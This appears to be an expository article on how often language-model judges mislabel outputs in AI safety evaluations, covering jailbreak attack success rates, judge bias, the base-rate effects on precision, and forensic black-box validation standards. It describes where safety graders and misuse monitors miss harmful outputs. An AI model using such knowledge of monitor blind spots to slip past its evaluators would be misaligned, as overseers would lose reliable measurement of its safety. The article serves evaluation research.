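# Error rates for model-based judges in AI safety evaluation

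## Model-based judges and the errors they make

A model-based judge is a language model that labels the output of another language model. In a safety evaluation, the label usually records whether the output is harmful or whether it is untrue. AI companies, government institutes and academic researchers use judges because their tests now produce thousands of outputs, sometimes hundreds of thousands, which is too many for people to read. Other names for a judge are "grader" and "autograder", and papers often call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model).

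A judge can err by flagging an acceptable output or by passing one that is harmful or untrue. Both errors directly affect the published result, so anyone relying on that result needs some idea of how common these errors are.

### From a request to a headline figure

To test whether a model will help with fraud, for example, testers might send it a request such as how to make a fake bank statement. They then give the judge a prompt containing the request, the model's output and a rubric, which is a set of written instructions on what counts as harmful. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, describes the simplest version, which is a single prompt with the instruction, the details of the task, a scale that explains each possible score, and the format of the reply. The judge's reply is the verdict, either a yes or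 no or a score between 0 and 1, which testers turn into a yes or no using a threshold.

Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, writes a judge as a function, E(q, r) → v, which takes a harmful question q and a response r and returns a verdict v. The verdict therefore depends on the judge as well as the response. Mu ran six published judges on the same 330 responses, using the same language model for the five that need one. JADES, which splits the harmful request into sub-questions and scores each, matched the human labels 95.2% of the time. The JailbreakBench judge, which gives a single overall verdict, matched them 85.5% of the time. But more structure does not always make a better judge, since Dev and colleagues found that breaking a rubric into sub-criteria did worse than a single plain prompt.

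Testers compute a headline figure from the judge's verdicts. In research on jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's training to refuse, the usual figure is the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests for which the judge labels the tested model's response as complying. Companies tend to report the complement, such as the "safe completion rate" in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and the "harmless response rates" that Anthropic reports for its model Claude Opus 5. OpenAI warns that its error rates (the tested model's, not the judge's) do not represent ordinary traffic, because it built its main test set from cases that earlier models handled badly. It also warns that readers should generally not compare the new scores with those in older reports, because graders, policies and datasets change over time.

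### Harm, truth and reference answers

A judge of harm decides whether an output gives dangerous help or breaks a policy, while a judge of truthfulness decides whether it is correct, which testers can often check against a known right answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes the standard setup, in which the judge receives a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and decides only whether the candidate is correct according to the reference. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) gave its judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, a known wrong answer as well as the right one. On 235 responses, the judge agreed with one human rater 90.2% of the time and with another 86.0%, while the two raters agreed with each other 95.7% of the time.

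Without a reference, the judge has to know the answer or work it out. *VerifyBench* (2025) includes a reference-free prompt, which gives the judge a mathematics problem and a solution and asks whether the solution is correct. Such a judge can fail because it gets the mathematics wrong.

Judges of harm mostly work without a reference answer, because a harmful request can have many different harmful replies. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) tested judges without reference answers and found them generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at spotting explicit harm such as violence. A likely reason is that violence is visible in the text, while the fault in financial advice may depend on rules and circumstances that the text leaves out.

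One exception is the judge in *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), which compared each output with a researcher-written summary of the unsafe answer expected for that question. Two annotators agreed with the judge on 96% and 95% of 100 examples. This agreement is high, but matching a text against a summary is easier than deciding from scratch whether the text is dangerous.

### Why judges replaced people and keyword lists

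Evaluators use model-based judges mostly because they cost less than human graders. Dev and colleagues call expert human graders the gold standard but say they are often too expensive to use. In several cases, their best judge matched or beat nonexpert human graders for less than a thousandth of the time and money, though the human comparison was a small pilot with three graders per task. Dev and colleagues also warn that human graders make mistakes, so even expert grades should be treated with some caution.

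The cheap alternative to human graders used to be a list of phrases. According to Mu, early jailbreak studies counted an attack as successful if the response did not begin with a stock refusal. Researchers still use such rules for large numbers of responses. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) applied one to about 215,000 responses. It counted a response as a jailbreak if it contained none of 30 refusal phrases, was at least ten characters long and was not an error message or a block by the provider. The rule is free and instant, and it always gives the same result for the same response. However, it misses responses that apologise and then comply, and it counts polite evasions as jailbreaks. A list can also include words that a compliant answer might use. *SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to make models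 that take spoken requests refuse harmful ones, counts refusals with a list that includes the word "avoid", so an answer that told a forger which mistakes to avoid would count as a refusal.

*JailbreakBench* (2024) found that a string-matching rule, which looks for keywords, agreed with human labels only 56% of the time, not much better than chance.

A language model can assess a response's meaning as well as its phrasing, but model-based judges introduced errors of their own. *LLM judges on trial*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists systematic errors such as giving higher grades to longer outputs and to outputs from models in the judge's own family. The institute concludes that evaluators must assess each judge on the specific task at hand. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of institutes and similar bodies from ten governments,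 tells evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to validate judges against human judgements on a representative sample. But the guide excludes safeguard and red-team tests, which account for much of the use of harm judges. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes consistent practices for valid evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

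### Counting the errors

To measure a judge's errors, human annotators label a set of outputs that the judge has also labelled, and researchers count how often each combination of human and judge labels occurs. Lin and colleagues did this for 500 outputs from five models, with and without their defence, including some produced under attack. The annotators did not know which model had written an output, whether the defence was on, or how the judge had labelled it.

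| | Judge passes the output | Judge flags the output |
|---|---|---|
| Human label: safe | 271 true negatives (TN) | 43 false positives (FP) |
| Human label: harmful | 3 false negatives (FN) | 183 true positives (TP) |

"Positive" here means harmful or untrue, much as a positive medical test indicates disease. But in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions, "positive" means correct, so its "false negatives" are good answers that the judge marked wrong. Under the definitions in the table above, these are false positives.

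Six measures come out of the four cells.

| Measure | Formula | Value for the 500 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | (TP + TN) / all outputs | 454/500 = 90.8% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 43/314 = 13.7% |
| False negative rate | FN / (FN + TP) | 3/186 = 1.6% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 183/226 = 81.0% |
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / all outputs | 186/500 = 37.2% |
| Cohen's kappa | (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) | 0.811 |

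The false positive rate is the share of truly safe outputs that the judge flags, and the false negative rate is the share of truly harmful outputs that it passes. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are truly harmful. Cohen's kappa adjusts for the agreement expected if two raters labeled at random. The annotators called 62.8% of the outputs safe and the judge passed 54.8%, so by chance both would call 34.4% safe and 16.8% harmful, for a total chance agreement of 51.2%. Observed agreement was 90.8%, so kappa is (0.908 − 0.512) / (1 − 0.512), or 0.811. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

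Lin and colleagues mistakenly give the false negative rate as 3/500, or 0.6%. Only 186 of the outputs were harmful, so the rate is 3/186, or 1.6%. The error makes little difference here. The same error matters more in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), which checked a judge on 270 responses, reports a false positive rate of 3.7%, and calls the judge "rarely too strict". That rate is 10 wrong flags divided by all 270 responses. The reported precision of 94.4% implies that only about 75 of the responses were safe, so the false positive rate is about 13%, almost the same as for the judge in *SARSteer*. The false negative rate is also about 13%, not the reported 9.6%.

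Judges' errors can follow a pattern. In all 43 false positives in *SARSteer*, the model refuses and then makes harmless remarks on the same topic, such as why the request is dangerous. The judge seems to react to the topic. Other judges lean towards leniency. *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, found that three of its judges missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable responses. For one of them, Fanar, misses outnumbered false alarms by about fourteen to one under one prompt and twenty to one under another.

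### When harmful outputs are rare

More than a third of the outputs in the *SARSteer* sample were harmful, which is what happens when researchers deliberately attack models and switch their defences off. Suppose instead that the same judge, with the same two error rates, labels 10,000 outputs of which 1% are harmful. It catches about 98 of the 100 harmful outputs. It also flags 13.7% of the 9,900 safe ones, which is about 1,356. Of some 1,454 flags, only 98 are right, so precision has fallen from 81% to about 7%. In general, with b for the base rate, FPR for the false positive rate and FNR for the false negative rate,

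precision = b(1 − FNR) / [b(1 − FNR) + (1 − b)FPR].

The judge also overestimates the share of harmful outputs, labelling 14.5% as harmful when only 1% are. Agreement falls only from 90.8% to 86.4%, and a judge that passed every output without reading it would score 99%. Kappa shows the problem much more clearly, falling from 0.81 to 0.11. The calculation assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same, but they may well change, because ordinary traffic might contain few of the refusals with commentary that this judge misclassified.

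Milder versions of this appear in real data. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) audited a judge on 855 responses from AI agents without stored memory, 83 of which people had labelled unsafe. The judge agreed with the human labels on 95% of the responses and had a false positive rate under 5%, yet only 79 of its 114 flags (69%) were correct. In Mu's comparison, 73 of the 330 responses were harmful, and the JailbreakBench judge had an agreement of 85.5% but a precision of 64.7%.

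The base rate of harmful responses can determine whether a headline figure is too high or too low. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* calls its attack success rates "conservative lower bounds", because its judge missed 26 harmful responses and wrongly flagged only 10 safe ones. But roughly 72% of the responses in that sample were harmful, so the judge had far more harmful responses to miss than safe ones to wrongly flag. With both error rates near 13%, the same judge would overstate the attack success rate for any model that complied less than half the time, so the figure would not be a lower bound.

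Courts in the United States already consider the "known or potential error rate" of a scientific technique. An evaluator who knows both of a judge's error rates can try to correct the headline figure for them. But those rates are measured on particular outputs, using particular human labels and a particular prompt, and a safety claim usually extends beyond all of these. What must an evaluator know about a judge's errors before its verdicts can support a claim that a model is safe?

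## The case for relying on agreement with human raters

Most evaluators test a model-based judge with one comparison. They have people and the judge label the same sample of outputs, then count how often the two agree. If the judge agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other, the evaluators treat it as another competent rater and use it to label the remaining outputs.

Agreement with human raters is appealing partly because it holds a model judge to no higher standard than a person. Nobody expects human graders to be infallible, so it would be strange to reject a model that errs no more often than they do.

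### Where the standard came from

Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans set an early pattern for checking judges against human labels in *TruthfulQA* (2021), a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They trained a version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to label answers true or false, using about 6,900 reference answers they wrote themselves and about 15,500 model answers that people had labelled. To test the judge, they left one model family at a time out of the training data and compared the judge's labels for that family's answers with human labels. The two matched 90% to 96% of the time. The test was fairly demanding because the judge had not been trained on any answers from that family, although it had been trained on the same questions.

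The comparison with human disagreement came to prominence with MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions that Zheng and colleagues introduced in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). They asked GPT-4 which of two answers was better and compared its choices with about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, and people agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures fell to 66% and 63%. People voted on which answer was more helpful, so these results are weak evidence of whether a model can recognise harm.

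Two judges for jailbreak research followed in 2024. For *HarmBench*, Mazeika and colleagues trained a version of Meta's Llama 2 to decide whether a response carries out a harmful request. It agreed with human labels on 93.2% of about 600 responses, compared with 88.4% for a prompted GPT-4. For *StrongREJECT*, Souly and colleagues collected human scores for 1,361 responses and compared them with a judge that scores harm from 0 to 1. The judge's scores differed from the human scores by 0.077 on average, but its average signed error, in which errors in opposite directions cancel out, was only 0.012. The signed error is more useful for a headline figure. Researchers have since found that judges of this kind do worse on outputs written to fool them.

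### What AI companies advise and disclose

Anthropic's general guidance, *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026), warns that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, which accompanies a $5 million grant programme, gives more specific advice on graders. It tells researchers to calibrate graders against human expert labels and report the agreement, consider scoring with a different model from the ones they are testing, and read a sample of transcripts by hand. Its list of common flaws includes having no human validation and "circular AI-as-judge", in which a model grades itself or a related model.

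This advice is sensible but incomplete. Anthropic suggests at least 100 distinct items for a complex multi-turn evaluation and at least 1,000 for a simpler one, but does not say how many human labels to collect or what minimum level of agreement to require. It also recommends measuring both harmful compliance and excessive refusal in the tested model, but does not ask for the corresponding pair of error rates for the grader, so a researcher could follow all of the advice and still publish only a single agreement figure.

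Anthropic's disclosures about its own graders vary. A post by its engineers on evaluating AI agents describes a firm that moved from manual grading to model graders with periodic human calibration. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) devotes about three pages of an appendix to evaluations of the company's automated monitoring of internal model use. In other cases, the company checks one model against another. For Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, staff regraded a subsample of 250 prompts with OpenAI's GPT-5. Scores differed most for Meta's Llama 4, so staff read those cases by hand and found that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of responses as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but did not engage with the request. The second grader helped staff choose which cases to review, but it could not have shown them cases that both graders got wrong.

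*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ambitious system with the same limit. After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation, and Claude replies with the type of harm, if any, and a priority score for human review. On Claude Fable 5, this flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. But the 78% measures agreement with another model. If the stronger classifier overlooks some kind of misuse, self-assessment can miss it too without lowering that figure. The paper also reports that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, which suggests that those methods, perhaps including the reference classifier, have gaps. Self-assessment is also a clear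 case of a model grading itself, which matters less for deciding what people should read first than for publishing a rate.

Some teams have found that they need a test other than agreement with human raters. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes 21 judges that monitor a set of AI products for schools. Only 0.6% of their flags were correct before the team softened the rubrics, chose a judge model separately for each task, and flagged an output only when repeated runs failed it unanimously. Precision then rose to 49%. With failures this rare, an agreement figure would probably not have revealed the false positives. Russell also reports that the judges caught every case in a synthetic set of egregious failures. It is less clear how well they caught subtler ones, since requiring unanimity makes it easier for a borderline failure to get through.

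### Why agreement might be enough

If people agree with each other only 81% of the time, as in MT-Bench, then a judge that agrees with them 85% of the time may have little room to improve, and some of its apparent errors will be the people's mistakes. Harm is not obviously easier to agree on. In *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), pairs of native speakers rated how specific various types of harm were to their country. Their weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement, was only about 0.5, even though all the raters had relevant expertise and had lived in the country for at least 15 years.

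Model judges would also be hard to replace with human readers. *XL-SafetyBench* tests 37 models with jailbreak prompts from ten countries, such as a request for help with a fraud based on South Korea's system of lump-sum housing deposits. Reading the roughly 57,000 responses at two minutes each would take 1,900 hours, and the readers would need to cover ten languages. Testing was already limited before anyone proposed stricter rules for judges. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which developers and researchers had used only 12 to evaluate state-of-the-art models by March 2024. If validating a judge took much more work, some of these tests would presumably not be run, and a rough measurement of how models respond to fraud requests in Korean is plausibly better than none.

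Moreover, many uses of a benchmark need only a ranking, and rankings can tolerate a lot of error. Suppose a judge has the same two error rates for every model. Then

share flagged = FPR + (1 − FPR − FNR) × true share of harmful outputs.

As long as a judge's false positive and false negative rates add up to less than 100%, it will flag a model with more harmful outputs more often, apart from sampling noise. For example, if both rates are 15%, a model that complies with 10% of harmful requests will score 22%, and one that complies with 30% will score 36%. The first model's score is more than twice its true rate, but the scores still rank the two models correctly.

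Choi and colleagues tested this on their own results. Their main judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, had agreed with human annotators on 82.9% of 700 jailbreak responses, with a kappa of 0.66. They ran 1,000 simulations in which they randomly flipped the judge's labels at rates based on the observed disagreements. They then repeated this with more errors, in one case assuming twice the error rate for five countries that their first round of human checks had not covered. The mean rank correlation with the original ranking, where 1 means an identical order, stayed between 0.933 and 0.975. The added errors also had little effect on another main finding, that among models built for particular countries, those with low attack success rates tended to give more irrelevant or incoherent replies. The correlation between the two changed from −0.810 to an average of −0.806.

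### Random errors and systematic ones

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation results do not rule out systematic bias. The stable rankings are also not very surprising. Among the ten leading models, attack success rates run from 2.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 98.8% for Mistral Large 3, and each figure is an average over about 4,500 responses. Random flips at any plausible rate would leave those two models far apart.

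The benchmark's numbers suggest that the judge's error rates differ between models. If the false positive rate were the same for every model, it could not exceed 2.8%, because the judge flagged only 2.8% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's responses. A uniform false negative rate could not exceed 1.2%, because the judge passed only 1.2% of Mistral Large 3's responses. A judge with error rates that low would disagree with the annotators on less than 3% of responses, but GPT-5.2, the judge, disagreed with them on 17%. The disagreements must therefore be much more common for some models than for others, so the formula above does not guarantee that the models are ranked in the right order.

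This could change the order in the middle of the table. Gemini 3 Flash has an attack success rate of 50.0% and GPT-5.4 has 47.1%, so GPT-5.4 looks slightly safer. But the judge, GPT-5.2, comes from the same family as GPT-5.4. If it understated GPT-5.4's rate by eight percentage points, the true figure would be about 55% and the order would reverse. There is no direct evidence that GPT-5.2 does this. The eight-point figure comes from *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, where a Gemini judge rated 26% of Gemini 3 Pro's responses safe and GPT-4o rated 18% safe. The paper treats that gap as evidence of "kinship bias", but the evidence is weak because the comparison covered only 150 responses from three models. If these were split evenly, the Gemini judge rated 13 of Gemini 3 Pro's 50 responses safe and GPT-4o rated 9 safe.

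A second piece of evidence comes from the other judges that Choi and colleagues tested. On 500 jailbreak responses, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the annotators 80.3% of the time and Qwen3.5 did so 84.2% of the time. If the two models made their errors independently, they would agree with each other on about 71% of responses. The kappa between them was 0.84, which implies that they agreed on about 92%. It also implies that on roughly 70 responses both models disagreed with the annotators, while independent errors would have produced about 16 such cases.

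Choi and colleagues take the agreement between judges as a sign that their findings do not depend on the choice of judge. That is a fair reading, but the judges would also agree if they shared a blind spot. Alternatively, the annotators may have been wrong and both models right. Only one person per country labelled the responses, so the data cannot separate these explanations. Nor can they show how often people agree with each other on this task, which we would need to know to tell whether 82.9% meets the usual standard. The annotators could also see which model had written each response, although their instructions told them to ignore it.

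Human raters also make errors, but when many people share the labelling, their individual biases partly cancel out. A single model judge applies the same bias to all 57,000 responses, and collecting more responses does not reduce it. A judge can therefore match the average human rater on agreement and still give a worse estimate of the overall rate than a group of such raters would.

Agreement and kappa do not show which way a judge leans. Consider three imaginary judges, each tested on 350 harmful and 350 safe responses.

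| Judge | Harmful responses passed | Safe responses flagged | Agreement | Kappa | Share labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 120 | 0 | 82.9% | 0.66 | 32.9% |
| Balanced | 60 | 60 | 82.9% | 0.66 | 50.0% |
| Strict | 0 | 120 | 82.9% | 0.66 | 67.1% |

All three judges match the published figures for GPT-5.2. The lenient judge misses 34% of harmful responses, the strict one misses none, and the attack success rates they produce differ by a factor of two. A reader who sees only the agreement and kappa cannot tell which judge produced the result.

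Cost is a good reason to run the benchmark with a judge, but it does little to justify reporting agreement alone. Choi and colleagues had already paid for 700 human labels, and counting the disagreements in each direction would have cost almost nothing more. The same is true for anyone who has enough labels to report agreement.

### Rebuilding a validation from its summary

In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, two experts labelled 270 of the study's 1,440 responses, and the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched them on 234. The paper reported how often the judge called safe responses unsafe and unsafe responses safe, but it divided both counts by the whole sample instead of dividing the first by the number of safe responses and the second by the number of unsafe ones.

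The summary figures are enough to rebuild the full table. The judge's 36 errors were 10 wrong flags and 26 misses, so the reported precision of 94.4% requires between 167 and 170 correct flags. Of those four counts, only 167 gives the paper's kappa of 0.692.

| | Judge passes the response | Judge flags the response |
|---|---|---|
| Human label: safe | 67 | 10 |
| Human label: unsafe | 26 | 167 |

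The false positive rate is 10/77, or 13.0%, and the false negative rate is 26/193, or 13.5%. With only 77 safe responses in the sample, the 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate is about 7% to 22%. The judge's confidence scores don't help find the errors, because they averaged 0.99 even though the judge was wrong about 13% of the time.

Whether the paper's attack success rates are lower bounds therefore depends on the kind of request. The judge flagged 84.4% of responses to requests phrased in the past tense, and that figure may well be a lower bound. It flagged 42.8% of responses to requests about the future, which is slightly too high if the same error rates apply.

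The paper reports a kappa of 0.692 for agreement between its two experts, but the reconstructed table gives exactly the same value for agreement between the judge and the human labels. This could be a coincidence, but a mislabelled figure seems more likely. If so, the paper never reports how often the experts agreed with each other, and there is nothing to compare the judge's 86.7% with.

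## The case for black-box testing on the forensic model

A judge's rate of agreement with people cannot show how often both are wrong. Forensic scientists have faced the same problem with human experts. In 2004, an FBI examiner matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to a lawyer in Oregon. Two colleagues and a court-appointed expert confirmed the match, but the print belonged to another man.

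A black-box study measures accuracy directly. The organisers give examiners items with known answers, such as bullets from guns the organisers fired themselves, and count the wrong answers. They do not need to understand how the examiners reach their conclusions, so in principle the same kind of test should work on a language model.

### How courts came to ask about error rates

For most of the twentieth century, many US courts admitted scientific evidence if experts in the field generally accepted the method behind it. The Supreme Court replaced this test in federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). It told trial courts to assess for themselves whether a method is scientifically valid. They could consider whether anyone had tested it, whether other scientists had reviewed it, what standards governed its use, how widely experts accepted it, and its "known or potential"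 error rate. Courts weigh these factors rather than requiring all of them, so they can still admit evidence from a method whose error rate nobody has measured.

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires expert testimony to rest on "reliable principles and methods" that are reliably applied to the facts of the case. A 2023 amendment spelled out that the side calling an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets these requirements. According to the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), many courts had been treating the requirements as questions of weight, letting the jury hear the testimony and decide how much to trust it.

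Most forensic fields did not have the error rates that Daubert called for. DNA analysis made the gap obvious. In 2002, FBI scientists used DNA to recheck hairs that examiners had matched under a microscope, and found that 11% of the matched hairs came from different people. In 2009 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the forensic sciences. It concluded that courts were admitting much forensic evidence, including bitemarks and firearm identifications, "without any meaningful scientific validation, determination of error rates, or reliability testing".

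### What counts as proof that a method works

The most detailed answer came in *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). The council examined seven methods of deciding whether two samples, such as a bullet from a crime scene and one from a suspect's gun, have the same source.

It distinguishes two kinds of validity. A method has foundational validity if empirical studies have measured its repeatability (the same examiner gets the same result again), reproducibility (different examiners get the same result) and accuracy, and found all three good enough for the intended use. There is no universal threshold. Validity as applied means that the examiner carried out a valid method properly in a particular case. To show this, examiners must have passed accuracy tests and must make their procedures and notes available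 to other scientists. They should also report the method's measured error rates and show that the samples in the studies resemble the evidence in the case.

How to establish a method's foundational validity depends on whether the method is objective or subjective. An objective method has steps so precisely defined that a machine, or a person using little judgement, could carry them out. Researchers can test each step separately, as they have done for DNA from a single person. In a subjective method, examiners decide which features matter and how much similarity is enough to declare a match. Nobody can inspect those steps, so PCAST treats the examiner's whole procedure as a black box and asks how often the answers are right.

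The council accepts no substitute for black-box testing. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified to an error rate of one in 11 million, because the FBI knew of only one mistake in 11 million identifications. That figure assumes the FBI learned of every mistake. FBI studies in which the correct answers were known suggest a rate of about one in several hundred. Examiners' experience has the same weakness, because they rarely find out whether they were right and so cannot learn much from their errors.

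Consensus is also weak evidence of accuracy. In the council's view, it "means little" that bitemark examiners defend bitemark examination. The same is true of the agreement between judges that Choi and colleagues found.

PCAST also sets out how to design a validation study:

- The organisers know the true answer for every item.
- The items match real cases in quality and difficulty, and there are enough of them to estimate error rates. Clean, complete fingerprints say little about accuracy on smudged partial ones.
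- Neither the examiners nor anyone they deal with knows the answers.
- The organisers fix the design and analysis in advance and have no stake in the result.
- Other scientists can see the data.
- Several separate groups reach similar conclusions.

The test should also use an open set, in which some questioned items have no match, as in real casework. In a closed-set study, the true source is always among the options, so an examiner can pick the closest match and never has to decide that nothing matches. PCAST (2017), an addendum to the original report, found that closed-set studies of firearms had understated false positives and inconclusive answers by a factor of more than 100.

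Even a good study describes examiners in general, so individuals also need regular proficiency tests. Ideally, laboratories would slip test items into ordinary casework, because people behave differently when they know they are being tested. Airport security inspectors already do this by sending weapons through checkpoints in ordinary luggage. Forensic proficiency tests have often been much easier, and the president of the leading US testing firm said publicly that "easy tests are favored by the community".

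Of the seven methods, only DNA analysis of simple samples and fingerprint analysis had clear support by these standards in 2016. Analysis of complex DNA mixtures had support within a narrow range. Firearms analysis had one well-designed study, and bitemark, footwear and hair comparison had none.

### Two studies of human examiners

The fingerprint study that PCAST cites as a model is *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011), by Ulery and colleagues. The FBI recruited 169 examiners, each of whom compared about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. Each pair contained a print of the kind found at crime scenes and a clear print taken deliberately, either from the same finger or from a different one.

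Five examiners made false positive errors, for an overall rate of 0.1%. The false negative rate was 7.5%, and 85% of the examiners made at least one false negative error. The examiners apparently preferred missing a true match to declaring a false one, which makes sense because a false match can send someone to prison.

When the council reviewed firearms analysis, it found only one suitable study, published by Ames Laboratory in 2014. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) later reported a larger one. The researchers sent packets of fired bullets and cartridge cases to 173 examiners in 41 US states, who made a total of 8,640 comparisons. Each comparison involved one questioned item and two items from the same known gun. The set was open, meaning that a questioned item did not necessarily have a match, and on average a third of the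 comparisons were true matches.

The researchers deliberately made the task hard. Most of the guns had barrels and slides made one after another in the same factory, which tend to leave similar marks, and the ammunition was steel, which takes marks less easily than brass. In the table, a false positive is a match that an examiner declared between items from different guns, and a false negative is a true match that an examiner ruled out.

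| Error | Errors / comparisons | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive, bullets | 20 / 2,842 | 0.656% | 0.305% to 1.42% |
| False positive, cartridge cases | 26 / 2,835 | 0.933% | 0.548% to 1.57% |
| False negative, bullets | 41 / 1,405 | 2.87% | 1.89% to 4.26% |
| False negative, cartridge cases | 25 / 1,420 | 1.87% | 1.16% to 2.99% |

The denominators include inconclusive answers, which lowers the rates considerably.

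The estimated rates differ a little from the raw fractions because error rates varied so much between examiners. Ten of the 173 examiners made all 20 false positives on bullets, and one of them declared matches in 4 of 18 non-matching comparisons. Monson and colleagues therefore used a beta-binomial model, which gives each examiner a separate error rate drawn from a common distribution. This widens the intervals. Treating every bullet comparison as an independent trial with the same chance of error would have given an interval of roughly 0.4% to 1.1% for false positives.

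Monson and colleagues suggest their error rates may be an upper limit for real casework, since most evidence is easier to compare than the study's samples. But the examiners were volunteers and knew they were in a study, which could have made the rates too low. The study has no data on the size of either effect. It was also not fully independent, because all three researchers worked for the FBI Laboratory, which carries out firearms examinations. They did exclude FBI examiners and kept the staff who dealt with participants apart from those who knew the answers.

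### What a perfect score leaves open

A study with no errors does not show that the error rate is zero. If the true error rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent tests without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% confidence bound is the value of p for which that chance is only 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large.

| Tests, all without an error | Upper 95% bound on the error rate |
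|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

PCAST wants juries to hear the upper bound on an error rate as well as the observed rate, because the true rate could reasonably be that high. After 100 tests with no errors, for example, the error rate could still be as high as 1 in 33. For the Ames study, the upper bound on the false-positive rate was 2.2%, or 1 in 46. Without such figures, people tend to assume that experts are almost infallible. Mock jurors in an online experiment guessed that fingerprint examiners wrongly declare a match about once in 5.5 million comparisons.

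The same arithmetic applies to judges. The *SARSteer* judge's false negative rate was 1.6% (3 of 186), with an upper 95% bound of 4.1%, so the judge might miss harmful outputs at more than twice the measured rate.

The error rate that needs a bound depends on the claim. Courts worry most about false positives, because they can lead to the conviction of innocent people. When a company reports that its model rarely complies with harmful requests, the false negative rate of the model-based judge matters more, because every harmful output the judge misses makes the model look safer.

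The formula also assumes that the tests are independent, but safety test sets often contain many variants of the same request. Suppose a set has 30 harmful requests in ten versions each, and for each request the judge gets either all ten versions right or all ten wrong. A perfect score on the 300 outputs then provides only as much evidence as 30 independent tests, and the upper bound is 9.5% instead of 1%.

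### What forensic practitioners objected to

The Justice Department criticised the 2016 report on the day it came out, arguing that PCAST had ignored numerous published studies that seemed to meet its own criteria and that this omission discredited the report. PCAST asked for the missing studies. It received replies from 26 parties, who cited more than 400 papers, most of which it had already reviewed. In December 2016 the department told PCAST that it had no additional studies to offer, which clearly undermined its objection.

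Many forensic organisations agreed that black-box tests were useful but thought that a field could also establish its validity in other ways, such as through research showing that every fingerprint is unique, or through training and professional standards. PCAST replied that none of them had identified another way to establish whether a subjective method works. Even if every fingerprint is unique, an examiner may not notice the difference between two similar ones.

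A committee of experts on hair and other materials acknowledged that nobody knew the error rate for hair comparison, but said this did not make the field less scientific. The council answered that the missing error rate was the central issue. Hair examiners may be more accurate than anyone has shown, but a court cannot sensibly weigh their evidence until someone measures their error rate.

The fingerprint examiners' committee raised the more practical worry that, if only black-box studies counted, they might use up the limited research money and leave little for studying how examiners reach their decisions. That work could eventually lead to objective methods that replace human judgement. PCAST largely agreed for methods that black-box studies had already shown to work, such as fingerprint analysis. For other methods, it said the field could either test the subjective method or develop an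 objective one.

The firearms committee defended closed sets and similar designs, arguing that examiners often begin a real case by sorting the ammunition from a crime scene into groups. The council replied that a study has to test the claim experts make in court, which is that a bullet came from a particular gun.

One dispute concerned software, which makes it the closest forensic parallel to a model-based judge. Two programs, STRMix and TrueAllele, had given different results on whether a DNA sample in a New York murder case contained a tiny contribution from the defendant. Mark Perlin, the developer of TrueAllele, told the council that empirical testing was unnecessary because the program's mathematics made it impossible to wrongly implicate someone. PCAST was not persuaded by this argument. Even if the mathematics is sound, it relies on assumptions about DNA profiles that can be wrong,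 and only tests on a range of known samples can show how much this matters.

NDAA (2016), a response from the National District Attorneys Association, pointed out that the council demanded independent studies while some of its own members had a stake in the outcome. This may be a reason to read the report sceptically, but it does little to weaken the argument. Readers can check the council's reasoning, but they usually cannot tell whether a study's organisers made the items easier.

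The dispute continued after the addendum, and in January 2021 the Justice Department issued a statement rejecting the idea that only black-box studies meeting a fixed set of criteria can validate a forensic method. This objection has some merit, because although measuring an error rate requires items with known answers, the number of studies needed is more of a convention. The council asked for at least two studies but left courts to decide whether one good study with some weaker support was enough.

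### The same test for AI evidence in court

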